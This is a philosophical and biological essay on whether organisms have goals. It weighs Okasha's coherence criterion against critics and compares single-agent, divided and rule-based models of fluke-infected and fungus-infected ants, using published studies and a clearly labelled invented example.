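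In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility by preventing the plant from making working pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so the loss of pollen doesn't stop these genes from being passed on, and they are passed on more if the plant makes more seeds instead. Okasha says that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant but can be a goal of the genes. Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondrial genes, or has decided to. We still regard people as agents even though they have plenty of inner conflicts.

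Statements about what a plant tolerates are easy to invent, but they have to predict something. "The plant tolerates sterility" predicts nothing, because if the plant had made good pollen, we could equally have said that it refuses to tolerate sterility. The divided model predicts that the genes responsible for the sterility will tend to pass through seeds and not through pollen. Comparing the models therefore gives a reason to change the description, which unity of purpose alone does not.

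Wilson has a harder example. Red fire ant workers with a certain version of a gene kill queens that lack it, whom they probably recognise by smell. One could say that the gene is eliminating its rival, but whole ants do the killing, and Wilson asks why we shouldn't simply say that these workers want to kill those queens. Both descriptions predict the same attacks. But the description in terms of workers has to specify which workers want this, and it can do so only by listing those that carry that version of the gene. The gene's interest explains why those are the workers that attack. This gives the divided model a modest advantage, but only for this behaviour. The ordinary description of the ant is still just as good for foraging or digging.

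Unity therefore comes in degrees, and a verdict may hold for only some of an animal's behaviour. Wilson thinks this weakens the requirement. It does mean that a tester can't use a general principle to decide when to stop treating an animal as one agent, but the tester can still compare the two models on the trait in question.

### Mayr's program and a hunting spider

An animal's evolutionary history explains why it has its traits, but doesn't show whether anything inside the animal now directs it toward an endpoint. Mayr thought that an evolved program directs it. The program consists mainly of instructions in DNA, and it encodes the endpoint before the process begins, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. A "closed" program is fixed, while an "open" one can take in what the animal learns. Feedback makes the process more accurate, but in Mayr's view the program makes it goal-directed.

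Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a program, yet nobody thinks a kicking leg is pursuing a goal. He also objected that we can't see these programs, so we must be judging goals by something else. Okasha rejects the second objection because how we discover a goal and what makes it a goal are different questions. He objects himself that the genome isn't much like a program. Whether a gene is active often depends on triggers in its surroundings, so it is misleading to describe the genome as a fixed set of instructions that starts everything off.

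Okasha would keep Mayr's idea that something internal makes a process goal-directed, but replace the program with an inner representation of the goal. A system might have a state that represents the endpoint, compare it with the actual situation, and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. Okasha prefers this account partly because cognitive science needs representations anyway and because it easily includes people who consciously pursue a goal. The account is weaker for development, because a tadpole's growth into a frog would count as goal-directed only if something in the tadpole, presumably in its genes, represented a frog, and whether genes represent anything is controversial. Okasha offers the account as the most promising way to defend real goals, not as an established theory.

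People can easily see a representation where there is none. *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, seems to scan the terrain before setting out, and it can take a detour to its prey even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. Okasha follows the psychologist Louise Barrett, who reports that experiments have shown the spider doesn't plan its route. It decides which way to move at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, and in its usual surroundings this rule takes it to the prey by the most direct route. Distinguishing the rule from a plan would require surroundings in which the lines lead away from the prey. A spider with a plan should then ignore the lines, while a spider with only the rule should follow them and fail to reach the prey.

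The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test of this kind for rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then trains it to dislike the food. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food, but if it continues, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also required that the animal learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, a requirement that Okasha thinks is too demanding. Dickinson argues that rats meet both requirements.

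The spider's eyes and legs work together as well as the rat's do, so we can't tell from coherence alone which animal represents its goal. The rule predicts the same detours as the goal does, and it should also predict the mistakes. The goal of catching prey still helps explain why spiders with this rule left more descendants than spiders without it.

### Are goals real or projected?

Okasha doubts that all the processes philosophers describe as goal-directed belong to one natural kind, a class whose members share some underlying nature. Biologists seldom call processes "goal-directed". He found 14,105 articles published between 1900 and 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 198 were in biology journals. The mechanisms also differ so much that knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help anyone understand how a salmon finds its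 stream. Psychologists have also found that people see purposes where there are none, starting in childhood. Perhaps a firefly's display and a tadpole's transformation have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone trying to do something.

If so, people project goals onto these processes. But Okasha doesn't think that unity of purpose is a projection. Most organisms' traits did in fact evolve to serve one end. A list of each trait's function would leave this out, while saying that the organism has a goal captures it. According to Wilson, Okasha's answer in the book to whether such talk is objective is "a bit of both". The jay's traits serve one end whether or not we are right to say that it wants anything.

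Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks that Okasha worries too much about whether organisms really are agents. Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, points out that scientific models are full of things that don't exist, such as fractions of a rabbit in models of rabbit populations. He judges a model by whether it leads to testable predictions. To predict a trait, biologists often work out its best possible value, which requires them to specify whose goal it serves. They needn't believe that the trait has reached this value.

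The two also disagree about what theory can contribute. In his book, Okasha concludes that no general theorem shows that natural selection maximises fitness, so biologists need evidence in each case that a trait is well adapted. Gardner replies that this misses the value of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which relates how much selection increases average fitness to the heritable variation in fitness. In Gardner's view, the theorem shows that the individual organism is the agent and that its goal is fitness, or inclusive fitness if relatives affect one another, though the theorem doesn't imply that animals will be perfect.

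Gardner says that a group of genetically identical individuals can also be an agent, because what is best for each member is best for the group. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can regard the cell as pursuing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's defence. He considers both descriptions valid because they lead to the same predictions. For the same reason, we can't use the criterion to choose between them based on predictions. Whether we attribute the goal to the parts or the whole matters only when their interests differ.

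Gardner's standard is more lenient than the criterion's third condition. A goal can be a useful tool because it suggests a good experiment, yet predict worse than a simple rule, as planning did for *Portia*. Thinking in terms of goals can also mislead biologists. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who think in terms of agents of "Darwinian paranoia", and Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no good examples and little argument. Walter Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, discusses the dangers because he thinks biologists and philosophers have neglected them. Bourrat and Barron give a clear example from the 1960s, when some biologists explained behaviour as being for the good of the species or group. Critics objected that this ignored what was happening to individuals. These biologists mistakenly assigned a goal to a whole group or species without checking whether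 its members had the same interests.

### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers go much further than Okasha or Gardner and hold that agency is a real property of all organisms, including bacteria, and that biology needs it as an explanation. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024) trace the concept's disappearance from biology to the mechanistic thinking that spread from the seventeenth century onward, which treated an organism as clockwork that something else had set in motion.

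In the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the version of this claim on which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can fully explain agency. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it only repeats that the wound heals, unless we can detect the goal separately from the healing. It doesn't help us predict when healing will fail, whereas knowing the signals that control inflammation and cell growth may. An experimenter also can't test whether "the whole organism" caused something, because any change to the whole also changes its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne recognise only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which selection explains, and the pursuit of mentally represented goals, which may be limited to a few kinds of animal.

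They also argue that persistence and plasticity can't identify a goal, since animals end up dead from many different starting points and despite many interruptions, but death isn't their goal. This is a good objection to a purely behavioural test. The criterion avoids it by considering the parts. An ordinary animal's heart, kidneys and immune system work against death throughout its life, and a tester can learn this by studying how the organs work now, without knowing how they evolved. The organs therefore provide some evidence about goals besides the outcome and the history of selection, although it may not be enough to single out one goal.

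Defenders of agency can reply that a property may be real even though mechanisms produce it, just as the freezing of water is real even though molecules produce it. This answers the claim that mechanisms make agency an illusion, but it doesn't show that agency explains anything that the mechanisms don't. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific account of agency to locate agency among the causes of what happens and to show that explanations can't do without it. The stronger claim has most difficulty meeting the second requirement. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which defends attributing goals very widely, accepts that natural selection alone could explain many adaptations and that homeostasis may need no mention of agency. Its case for agency rests on the new experiments that the idea inspires, which is close to Gardner's reason for using it.

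Okasha's argument survives most of this criticism because he claims less. He says that an organism's unity, which selection explains, makes it reasonable to describe the organism as having a goal, not that this unity causes its wounds to heal.

### Is coherence part of having a goal?

Coherence is not enough for a goal. Desmond (2023), in a draft of *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, observes that robot lawnmowers, cars and bottle openers have unity of purpose. A bottle opener's parts all help to open bottles, but it fails the criterion's first condition because it won't open any unless someone picks it up. A robot lawnmower that finds its way around flower beds might pass, since the criterion doesn't require a system's goal to originate with the system.

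Whether having a goal requires coherence depends on the kind of goal. A jay need not wish or plan to leave offspring for a biologist to be right that it has that goal. The biologist is right because the jay's traits evolved to serve that end, so part of what it means for the jay to have the goal is that its traits serve the same end. If the traits had evolved to serve several incompatible ends, the jay would not have some further, hidden goal.

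A goal that the jay represents is different. Suppose a nerve injury makes the jay's wings carry it away from its stored food whenever it tries to fly there, but something in its brain still represents the food and directs each attempt. Most people would say that the jay is trying to reach the food. If they are right, coherence is good evidence of a goal in healthy jays, but not part of having one. The injured bird as a whole would not meet the criterion, though the part of its brain that directs the attempts might.

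Okasha himself thinks that an organism must have unity for us to sensibly describe it as an agent. He applies the same condition to people, and thinks that if someone's goals and actions conflicted badly enough, we could no longer say what that person wanted. This may be true even of goals that an animal represents, because we work out what it represents largely from how its actions fit together. With one injured wing, the jay still acts coherently enough for us to recognise its goal. If its eyes, memory and legs were also working against each other, we would have no grounds for saying that it was after the food.

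## An ant infected with the lancet liver fluke

A jay with an injured wing misses its stored food, but nothing else benefits from its failures. An infected ant that climbs a plant and waits there harms itself and may benefit the fluke. Divided models are meant for cases like this, where the same behaviour works against one endpoint and suits another.

The lancet liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*, needs three hosts. Adult flukes live in the liver of a sheep, deer or other grazing mammal, and their eggs leave in its droppings. A land snail eats the eggs, which hatch inside it. The larvae multiply asexually, producing many genetically identical copies, and the snail sheds them in balls of slime, which ants eat. Inside the ant, most larvae settle in the gaster, the rear part of the body, and form cysts. Usually just one travels to the suboesophageal ganglion, a nerve centre below the gullet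 that controls the jaws. If a mammal swallows the ant, the larvae leave their cysts in its gut, move to its liver and mature.

The larva in the ant's head forms no cyst, so parasitologists presume that it can't infect the mammal, and it probably dies without offspring. But its clones in the ant's abdomen can still pass on its genes. Charles Criscione and colleagues compared the genes of brain flukes with those of flukes in the same ant's abdomen, and *ASP members find role for kin selection in manipulation*, from the American Society of Parasitologists, reports that genetically identical larvae do enter ants together. Strictly speaking, "the fluke's goal" belongs to a group of clones and is to get some of them into a mammal.

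### What infected ants do

Okasha describes the infected ant as climbing every evening. That is roughly right in summer, but the ants seem to respond to temperature rather than the time of day. *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface* (Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues, 2018) describes ants in a park in Alberta, Canada, that leave their nests on cool evenings and bite into flower petals. They let go the next day if the air warms above 18–20 °C, but in cool weather they may stay attached for up to a week. While attached, they don't feed or defend themselves.

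Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, studied a related species of ant in a Danish forest. They watched four anthills for 131.5 hours on 13 days over a year. At least six times each day, they counted the ants biting plants near each hill, while a logger recorded the temperature and humidity at the ants' height. They also touched the ants to check that they had flukes, because a fungus in the same forest makes ants bite plants too. Ants with flukes stir slightly when touched, while ants with the fungus stay motionless. They reported 1,264 biting ants, but most were unmarked, so some may have been counted more than once.

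Temperature was the best predictor of biting, and each extra degree lowered the odds by about 10 percent. (Gasque and Fredensborg write that 11 percent of the ants let go, but the coefficient in their model describes odds.) The odds are relative to the largest number of ants biting at the same hill on the same day, since nobody knew how many infected ants were out of sight. Once the model included temperature, the time of day made no detectable difference.

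The researchers also glued numbered tags to 172 biting ants and saw 126 of them again. Tagged ants switched between biting and not biting more often on days when the temperature varied more, about once on a day with a range of 5 degrees and twice on a day with a range of 15. Of 30 tagged ants that were biting on a September evening, 29 were still in the same place the next morning. No ants stayed attached all day until the middle of September, but up to a third did in the cooler weeks afterward. The researchers found flukes in 97 percent of the 174 biting ants they dissected and in none of 80 ants from the nests.

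Martín-Vega and colleagues used X-ray scans to build three-dimensional images of 18 ant heads, 12 from ants that had been biting flowers and 6 from uninfected ants. Every infected head had at least one larva, not enclosed in a cyst, at the front of the ganglion, where the nerve cells that close the jaws have their branches. Closer scans of two heads showed a larva's sucker touching the nerve tissue. One of these heads contained three larvae, and only the one furthest forward was touching the tissue.

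The fluke is therefore well placed to affect the jaws. But the evidence of contact comes from only two ants, and the researchers collected all the infected ants while they were biting, so the scans can't show whether the larva moves when an ant lets go. Martín-Vega and colleagues point out that the larva's location alone can't explain why the ant bites at one temperature and behaves normally at another.

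### Warm days and cool days

Suppose the proposed endpoint is roughly to stay alive and help the colony raise young, which is what an ordinary worker ant's traits serve. An infected ant may pass the test if the range of environments includes only days above 20 °C. On those days it lets go of its plant and goes back to work, and the goal predicts its foraging about as well as it predicts any other ant's. The ant fails if the range includes cool evenings, when something inside it regularly works against the endpoint and it stops feeding and sits where a sheep may eat it.

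Ants in Denmark and Alberta can't avoid cool evenings, so a tester who wanted to know how infected ants behave in general would have to observe them on cool evenings too.

The ant fails the test whether or not the tester counts the fluke as part of the system, but for different reasons. If the fluke is included, it is a part that works against the endpoint, so the second condition fails. If it is excluded, it is part of the ant's surroundings, like the weather. The ant's own parts may then be fully coherent, but the ant still fails the first condition when it is cool, because it doesn't return to its course until the weather changes.

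The evidence that infected ants behave normally on warm days is weaker than one might expect. Martín-Vega and colleagues write that marked ants returned to the nest, did typical worker tasks and attached to the same petal the next day, but they cite their own unpublished observations. There are also signs that infected ants are not quite normal even when warm. In *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026) report that infected ants had 22 percent less serotonin in their brains than uninfected ants at 25 °C. In other ant species, serotonin rises and falls with foraging activity. Li and colleagues have also seen infected ants linger on a plant for minutes or hours after letting go. Close observation on warm days might show that infected ants forage less than their nestmates.

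### Scoring three models

We can compare the models with a small invented example. An observer checks one infected ant 20 times, 10 times when it is warm and 10 times when it is cool, and records only whether it is biting a plant. It is biting on 1 of the warm checks and 9 of the cool ones. The observer considers three models:

- **Single-agent model:** the ant pursues its own endpoint, so it should never be biting.
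- **Divided model:** the ant's goal controls its behaviour when it is warm and the fluke's goal does when it is cool, so it should be biting only when it is cool.
- **Temperature rule:** the ant bites when it is cool and not when it is warm. The rule doesn't mention goals.

Each model also has an error rate, which is the chance that the ant does the opposite of what the model predicts. We can set each model's error rate to the value that makes the model fit best. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to what happened. The closer this is to zero, the better the model fits.

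The divided model is right 18 times and wrong twice, so its best-fitting error rate is 10 percent. Its log-likelihood is 18 × ln 0.9 + 2 × ln 0.1, or −6.50. The temperature rule makes the same predictions, so it has the same log-likelihood. The single-agent model is right 10 times and wrong 10 times, so its best-fitting error rate is 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. Its log-likelihood is 20 × ln 0.5, or −13.86.

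The penalty for complexity is 1 point for each thing the model has to specify, whether a goal, a switching temperature or an error rate.

| Model (invented figures) | Log-likelihood | What it specifies | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent model | −13.86 | One goal, error rate | 2 | −15.86 |
| Divided model | −6.50 | Two goals, switching temperature, error rate | 4 | −10.50 |
| Temperature rule | −6.50 | Switching temperature, error rate | 2 | −8.50 |

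The divided model easily beats the single-agent model, and would still do so if the penalty per item were 3 points instead of 1. But it can't beat the temperature rule, because the two make the same prediction on every check and the divided model has more to specify. More observations of the same kind wouldn't change this, since they would raise or lower both scores equally. One could dispute the penalties, for example by adding one to the rule for specifying that the ant bites, but the result would then depend on how penalties are assigned rather than on the ant's behavior.

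On the warm checks alone, the ranking of the first two models reverses. Each is right nine times out of ten and has a log-likelihood of −3.25, so the single-agent model scores 2 points better because it is less complex. The ant can therefore look like a single agent over one range and not over another.

Real ants are less predictable than the invented ant. In the Danish study, a linear fit to temperature accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in biting. On one day of Li and colleagues' experiment, 38 of 57 infected ants attached themselves in a chamber at 10 °C. A comparison using real data would probably rank the models in the same order, but it would need more observations.

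A fourth model gives the whole ant a single goal, the fluke's. The fluke needs its ant alive until a mammal eats it, so feeding and sheltering on warm days also serve the fluke. Gasque and Fredensborg suggest that letting go in the heat protects the parasite by protecting its host. This model fits the 20 checks as well as the divided model and has one fewer goal to specify, so it scores −9.50. To tell the two models apart, we would have to look at behaviour that helps the colony but not the fluke, such as feeding the young or fighting off intruders. If infected ants do these things on warm days as readily as other ants do, the ant's own goal still belongs in the description. The unpublished observations of typical work in the nest suggest that they do, but a careful count would be better evidence.

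### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a general method for comparisons like this one. They describe a system either as a device, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses actions that serve some goal in its environment and occasionally makes mistakes. They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. They then calculate how probable the observed behaviour is according to all the devices under consideration, averaged by their prior weights, and do the same for the agents. Bayes' rule turns the results into a probability that the system is an agent:

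P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The prior weights penalise complexity. In the idealised version of the method, a device whose description is *n* bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves that weight. The penalties in the ant example can also be read as logarithms of prior weights. The scores then give the temperature rule a probability of about 88 percent, the divided model about 12 percent and the single-agent model less than 0.1 percent, if these are the only three candidates.

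Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the log-likelihood was −11.31 for the agents and −18.16 for the devices, so the method classified it as an agent. It also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle moved along the walls, the log-likelihood was −45.55 for the agents and −20.09 for the devices, so the method classified it as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains everything this triangle does, even though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls.

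The infected ant's biting is like the wall-following in that one short rule describes it. But a system can be reactive without being a device in this sense. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that picked moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. If infected ants reached exposed places by many different means, a goal might be the shorter description for them too.

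One trajectory is closer to the ant's situation. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, but changes course before reaching it and goes to the green one. A model of an agent with one fixed goal fits this path poorly, with a log-likelihood of −92.14. Even the device models fit better, at −64.49, but a model of an agent that can switch goals fits better still, at −30.30. So the method can attribute more than one goal to a system, as long as the system seldom switches between them.

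The ant switches often. The method sets the chance of a switch at step *t* to 1/(*t* + 1), so each switch carries a penalty of about ln(*t* + 1) points, plus a further penalty for choosing the new goal. If the 20 checks alternated between warm and cool, a model that switched with the temperature would switch 19 times, with a total penalty of at least 42 points, and would do much worse than tossing a coin. If all the warm checks came first, it would switch only once, with a penalty of about 2.4 points plus the one for choosing the goal. The order of the checks shouldn't matter this much, because we can predict the ant's switches from the temperature. The divided model avoids the problem by including the switching temperature, but the temperature rule needs no other information.

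The method compares agents with devices, and the infected ant may be part agent and part device. Assuming a goal predicts its foraging well, while a rule is enough to predict its biting. The best description of all its behavior might therefore be an ordinary ant with an added reflex that takes over in the cold. That would be a kind of divided model in which only one part has a goal.

### Separating the fluke's goal from the temperature

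To test the divided model against the temperature rule, we need conditions in which their predictions differ. Removing the fluke wouldn't be enough, because although a cured ant would presumably stop biting, the temperature rule predicts this too, since it applies only to infected ants. For the same reason, the rule allows for uninfected ants that stay in the nest on cool evenings.

A better experiment would vary temperature and the presence of grazing animals independently. The experimenter could keep some infected ants on grass at 22 °C, warm enough for them to let go but probably not dangerous, with sheep grazing just beyond a fence. Others would stay at 10 °C with no sheep nearby. If the fluke pursues its goal flexibly, it should make at least some of the warm ants climb when sheep are close. The temperature rule predicts that the warm ants will stay down and the cool ants will bite anyway.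 With an error rate of 10 percent, a model that is right on 9 of 10 new checks scores −3.25, and one that is right on only 1 scores −20.83. Ten checks in which the predictions differ would therefore be enough to overcome any reasonable penalty for a second goal. The experimenter could also remove the plants to see whether the ants find another exposed place to wait.

The Danish results already suggest how this would turn out. Roe deer are most active around dawn and dusk, so if the fluke tracked them by anything besides temperature, the time of day should have helped to predict biting even after Gasque and Fredensborg allowed for temperature. It did not. This isn't conclusive, because on a cool day an ant can stay attached through midday without overheating, and the fluke loses nothing by it. But the fluke probably uses a simple rule, as the hunting spider *Portia* does when it follows horizontal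 lines.

The second goal may still be right in the evolutionary sense. In that case, we would expect natural selection to have adjusted the switching temperature to local conditions over many generations, but we wouldn't expect a fluke to respond to sheep during its lifetime. Where the animals that eat the ants feed at warmer times of day, infected ants should hold on at higher temperatures, as long as the heat doesn't kill them. A researcher could test this by collecting infected ants from several regions and warming them slowly in the same chamber. Infecting the same stock of ants with flukes from each region would be a better test, because it would rule out differences between the ants, but Martín-Vega and colleagues wrote in 2018 that infecting ants in the laboratory was not yet feasible.

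### Prediction and understanding

Okasha writes that biologists who treat the infected ant as a fully unified agent "will not understand what they see". As a claim about prediction, this is only partly true. A biologist who expects the ant to pursue its own survival will mispredict its behavior on the first cool evening. But after watching for a week, the same biologist could decide that these ants like to rest on plants in the cold. That hypothesis still treats the ant as unified, and it predicts the biting as well as either of the two leading models does.

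This biologist lacks an explanation. If ants simply like to rest on plants, it is hard to see why nearly all the ants that do so contain flukes, or why they choose places where they are easy to eat. The temperature rule doesn't explain this either. We can use it to predict when the ant will bite, but not to explain why the rule exists or why it applies to infected ants. The fluke's life cycle can explain both the ants' behavior and the rule. Ancestors of the fluke that made ants bite plants in the cool hours, when mammals were grazing, left more descendants than those that did not. Biologists would describe the biting as part of the fluke's extended phenotype, meaning the effects of its genes outside its own body.

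Okasha is mainly concerned with evolutionary explanations of this kind, and his claim holds up well when read that way. It is also consistent with the scores. The temperature rule won because the 20 checks covered only ordinary warm and cool days, and the second goal didn't improve the predictions for those days. The second goal does improve predictions over a wider range that includes other regions and other flukes. Martín-Vega and colleagues mention closely related flukes that settle in other parts of an ant's brain. The ants they infect don't cling to plants, but they behave in other ways that make the next host more likely to eat them. A rule about cold and biting can't predict this, but someone who knew only that these flukes also had to get eaten might have guessed it.

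Saying that the fluke has a goal is a stronger claim than saying that the biting has a function. By Okasha's standard, the fluke's traits must also serve a single end. They seem to, if we count its clones' reproduction as well as its own. The larva in the brain gives up its own chance to reproduce, so it would fail as badly as the ant in a test that used only its own offspring as the endpoint.

### Is the ant just malfunctioning?

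A sceptic could say that the ant's behaviour is evidence of damage, not of a second goal. A worm presses on a nerve centre, the ant's jaws lock in the cold, and this happens to benefit the worm. People with a fever shiver and stay in bed, and we don't usually conclude that the virus has the goal of keeping them there.

Li and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They compared ants at four stages, from just before they bit a plant until at least 40 minutes after they let go, and pooled six brains in each of 48 samples. During biting, the brains of infected ants contained about 2.9 times as much adenosine as those of uninfected ants. Adenosine dampens nerve activity and helps to regulate sleep in insects, but it can also rise because of tissue damage, an immune response or lack of sleep. Some bees and wasps spend the night on plants in a state much like that of the biting ants,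 so perhaps the fluke merely makes the ant sleep in the wrong place. Li and colleagues don't know whether the adenosine causes the biting or results from hours of fasting and clenched jaws. They also compared 85 molecules, so some differences could be due to chance.

However, general sickness doesn't fit the behaviour very well. The ant leaves its nest, climbs, bites, holds on and lets go when the temperature rises, and it can repeat this for much of the summer. Parasitologists broadly agree that the change in behaviour doesn't depend on how many cysts the ant carries, though a sicker ant should presumably behave more strangely. Martín-Vega and colleagues found between 6 and 98 cysts in each of the five gasters they scanned, and saw no obvious damage to the ganglion around the larva. Li and colleagues found different chemical changes when the ants were biting and after they let go, which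 is hard to explain by a single fault that comes and goes with the temperature.

More importantly, a malfunction can serve a goal. A burglar who cuts an alarm's wires makes it malfunction, and its silence helps him break in. Even if the fluke works by damaging tissue and setting off ordinary sleep, natural selection may have favoured flukes that did this damage in this place. To show that the biting is only a malfunction, the sceptic would have to show that it did not evolve because it helps the fluke. Injecting adenosine into uninfected ants, as Li and colleagues propose, would reveal more about the mechanism but not about why the biting evolved.

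The sceptic is right that important evidence is missing. Neither the Danish study nor the two Canadian ones measured whether mammals swallow biting ants more often than other infected ants. All three rely on the life cycle and on the match between cool hours and grazing. The fluke very plausibly benefits, since its larvae can't mature unless a mammal eats the ant, and an ant at the top of a plant is surely easier to swallow than one underground. But this is weaker evidence than a measured increase in transmission, which is one of the things biologists look for before calling such a change an adaptation of the parasite.

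The infected ant fails the coherence test whether its biting is a malfunction or a manipulation, but which one it is affects what should replace the single-agent model. If the biting is only damage, we should describe an ant with a fault. If it evolved because it gets flukes into mammals, we also need the fluke's goal, at least to explain where the fault came from.

### The interests of the colony

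Okasha says the climb detracts from the ant's goal of survival and reproduction. But the ants in these studies are workers, which seldom reproduce. Their traits evolved mostly because they help the colony's queen, usually a relative, to raise more young. A worker will often risk its life for the nest, so dying on a blade of grass doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

This is a good reason to restate the endpoint, and to consider survival alone a poor choice for a worker. But the climb also works against the colony's reproduction. While attached, the ant brings back no food and guards nothing, and if a sheep eats it, the colony loses a worker. By contrast, a honeybee that dies stinging an intruder protects the hive.

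The climb is unlikely to help the colony by keeping the infection away from the nest. Ants catch the fluke from snail slime and not from one another, so an infected worker in the nest is no danger to its relatives. Climbing helps the fluke to reach a mammal, whose droppings may infect more snails near the anthill, so the colony would, if anything, be better off if the worker stayed in the nest.

The loss to the colony may be small, though. None of the 80 ants that Gasque and Fredensborg took from the nests was infected, so flukes may affect only a small share of the workers at any time. A large colony can lose a few workers and still produce almost as many young, whereas a solitary insect that spent its nights where a sheep could eat it would risk all its future offspring. A tester who measured only how many new queens and males the colony produced might not notice that some workers were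 spending the night on the grass.

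## Fungus-infected ants and Toxoplasma-infected rodents

The liver fluke probably gains when its ant clings to a blade of grass, but the researchers who studied those ants did not measure the gain. The gain is easier to test in some fungi that infect ants. The fungus grows out of the ant's dead body, so a researcher can move the body and see whether the fungus still grows. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reportedly makes rats approach the smell of cats, is a harder case because researchers disagree about what the infection changes in a rodent and who gains from it.

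### Where the ants die

Workers of *Camponotus leonardi*, a carpenter ant in Thailand, nest high in the canopy and seldom come down to the forest floor. Those that do may pick up spores of the fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*. An infected worker eventually leaves the nest, comes down to low plants, bites into the underside of a leaf and dies there. Over the next week or two, a stalk grows out of the back of its head, and the fungus shoots spores from the stalk onto about a square metre of ground below.

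Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, recorded where 51 of these ants had died. All were on the underside of a leaf, on average 25 centimetres above the soil, and they tended to be on the north-northwest side of the plant. Nearly all had bitten a vein. Pontoppidan, Himaman and colleagues (2009), in *Graveyards on the Move*, searched the leaves over 1,360 square metres of the same forest and found 2,243 dead ants in dense patches that they called graveyards, but only two living workers of the main host species.

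In *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011) watched 12 infected ants for a total of about 20 hours. The ants wandered alone over low plants. Convulsions often made them fall to the ground, and each time they climbed another small plant. The researchers timed the final bite of 16 ants, and all of them bit around noon. Healthy workers of this species don't bite leaves. The team also took 13 apparently healthy ants from a trail and put them on the ground nearby. A spider ate one, and the others headed back up into the canopy, typically within half an hour.

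Fungal cells packed the heads of the biting ants. They lay between the fibres of the jaw muscles and around the brain, but not inside the fibres or the brain. The jaw muscles were wasting away, which keeps the jaws locked on the leaf after death, although the ants had still been able to groom themselves a few hours earlier. *Seeing Through an Ant's Eyes* (Parise, Tibbett and Pickles, 2025) reports that Fredericksen and colleagues found much the same in 2017 when they examined another species of carpenter ant with an electron microscope. The fungus had spread through the body and formed structures around the muscles, but it fed on the brain only after the ant had fastened itself in place. So the fungus doesn't make the ant climb and bite by growing into its brain.

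### Moving the bodies

To test whether the place of death affects the fungus, Andersen's team moved freshly dead ants. They put 16 on the ground, and 14 of these disappeared within a day, probably because scavengers took them or heavy rain washed them away. The fungus in the other two grew abnormally before they disappeared too. The team hoisted seven more, still attached to their leaves, to a sheltered board 15 metres up, near a nest. None of these disappeared, but the fungus grew abnormally, stopped growing within two weeks and never produced a stalk. The air there was warmer and drier than near the ground, and its temperature and humidity varied more.

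This is good evidence that the fungus does much better where the ants die than on the ground or in the canopy. But Andersen and colleagues didn't try a height of one metre or the south side of a plant, so the experiment can't show that 25 centimetres or the north-northwest side is best. They also didn't take ants down and put them back at the same height, which would have shown how much the handling itself harmed the fungus. Ants of the genus *Polyrhachis*, which are rarer hosts, died at an average height of 78 centimetres and over a much wider range of heights. The fungus may be poorly adapted to these ants, or any height below a metre may be good enough.

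The experiment also bears on whether the behaviour benefits the colony. A sick worker that leaves the nest might be protecting its relatives from infection. This explanation made little sense for the fluke, which ants don't catch from each other, but the fungus does pass from one ant to the next, so leaving the nest could serve the colony, at least in part. The bite is harder to explain that way. If the behaviour had evolved to serve the colony, we would expect infected workers to let go, because a worker that died on the ground would usually be gone by the next day, while one that dies clamped to a leaf vein will drop spores for weeks on ground that its nestmates may cross.

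### The extended phenotype

Biologists usually think of an organism's phenotype, the observable effects of its genes, as ending at its skin. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that this boundary is arbitrary. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett sorts Dawkins's examples into three kinds. Some are things animals build, such as a beaver's dam or a spider's web. Others are changes a parasite makes in the behaviour of the host it lives in. The rest act at a distance, as when a cuckoo chick's calls get a reed warbler to bring it food, which benefits the cuckoo's genes rather than the warbler's.

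Dawkins's "central theorem" is that an animal's behaviour tends to promote the survival of the genes "for" that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in that animal's body. By a gene "for" a behaviour he meant only one that makes the behaviour more likely under typical conditions. The theorem gives a biologist who sees an animal harming itself a reason to look for another organism's genes as the cause. But it doesn't identify that organism or rule out that the animal is merely ill.

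Strictly speaking, calling the ant's bite part of the fungus's phenotype implies that fungal genes make a difference to it. The ants' final acts do vary with the species of *Ophiocordyceps*. Ants infected with one species bite bark, while those infected with another cling to twigs. But each fungus also infects a different kind of ant, so the difference could come from the ants.

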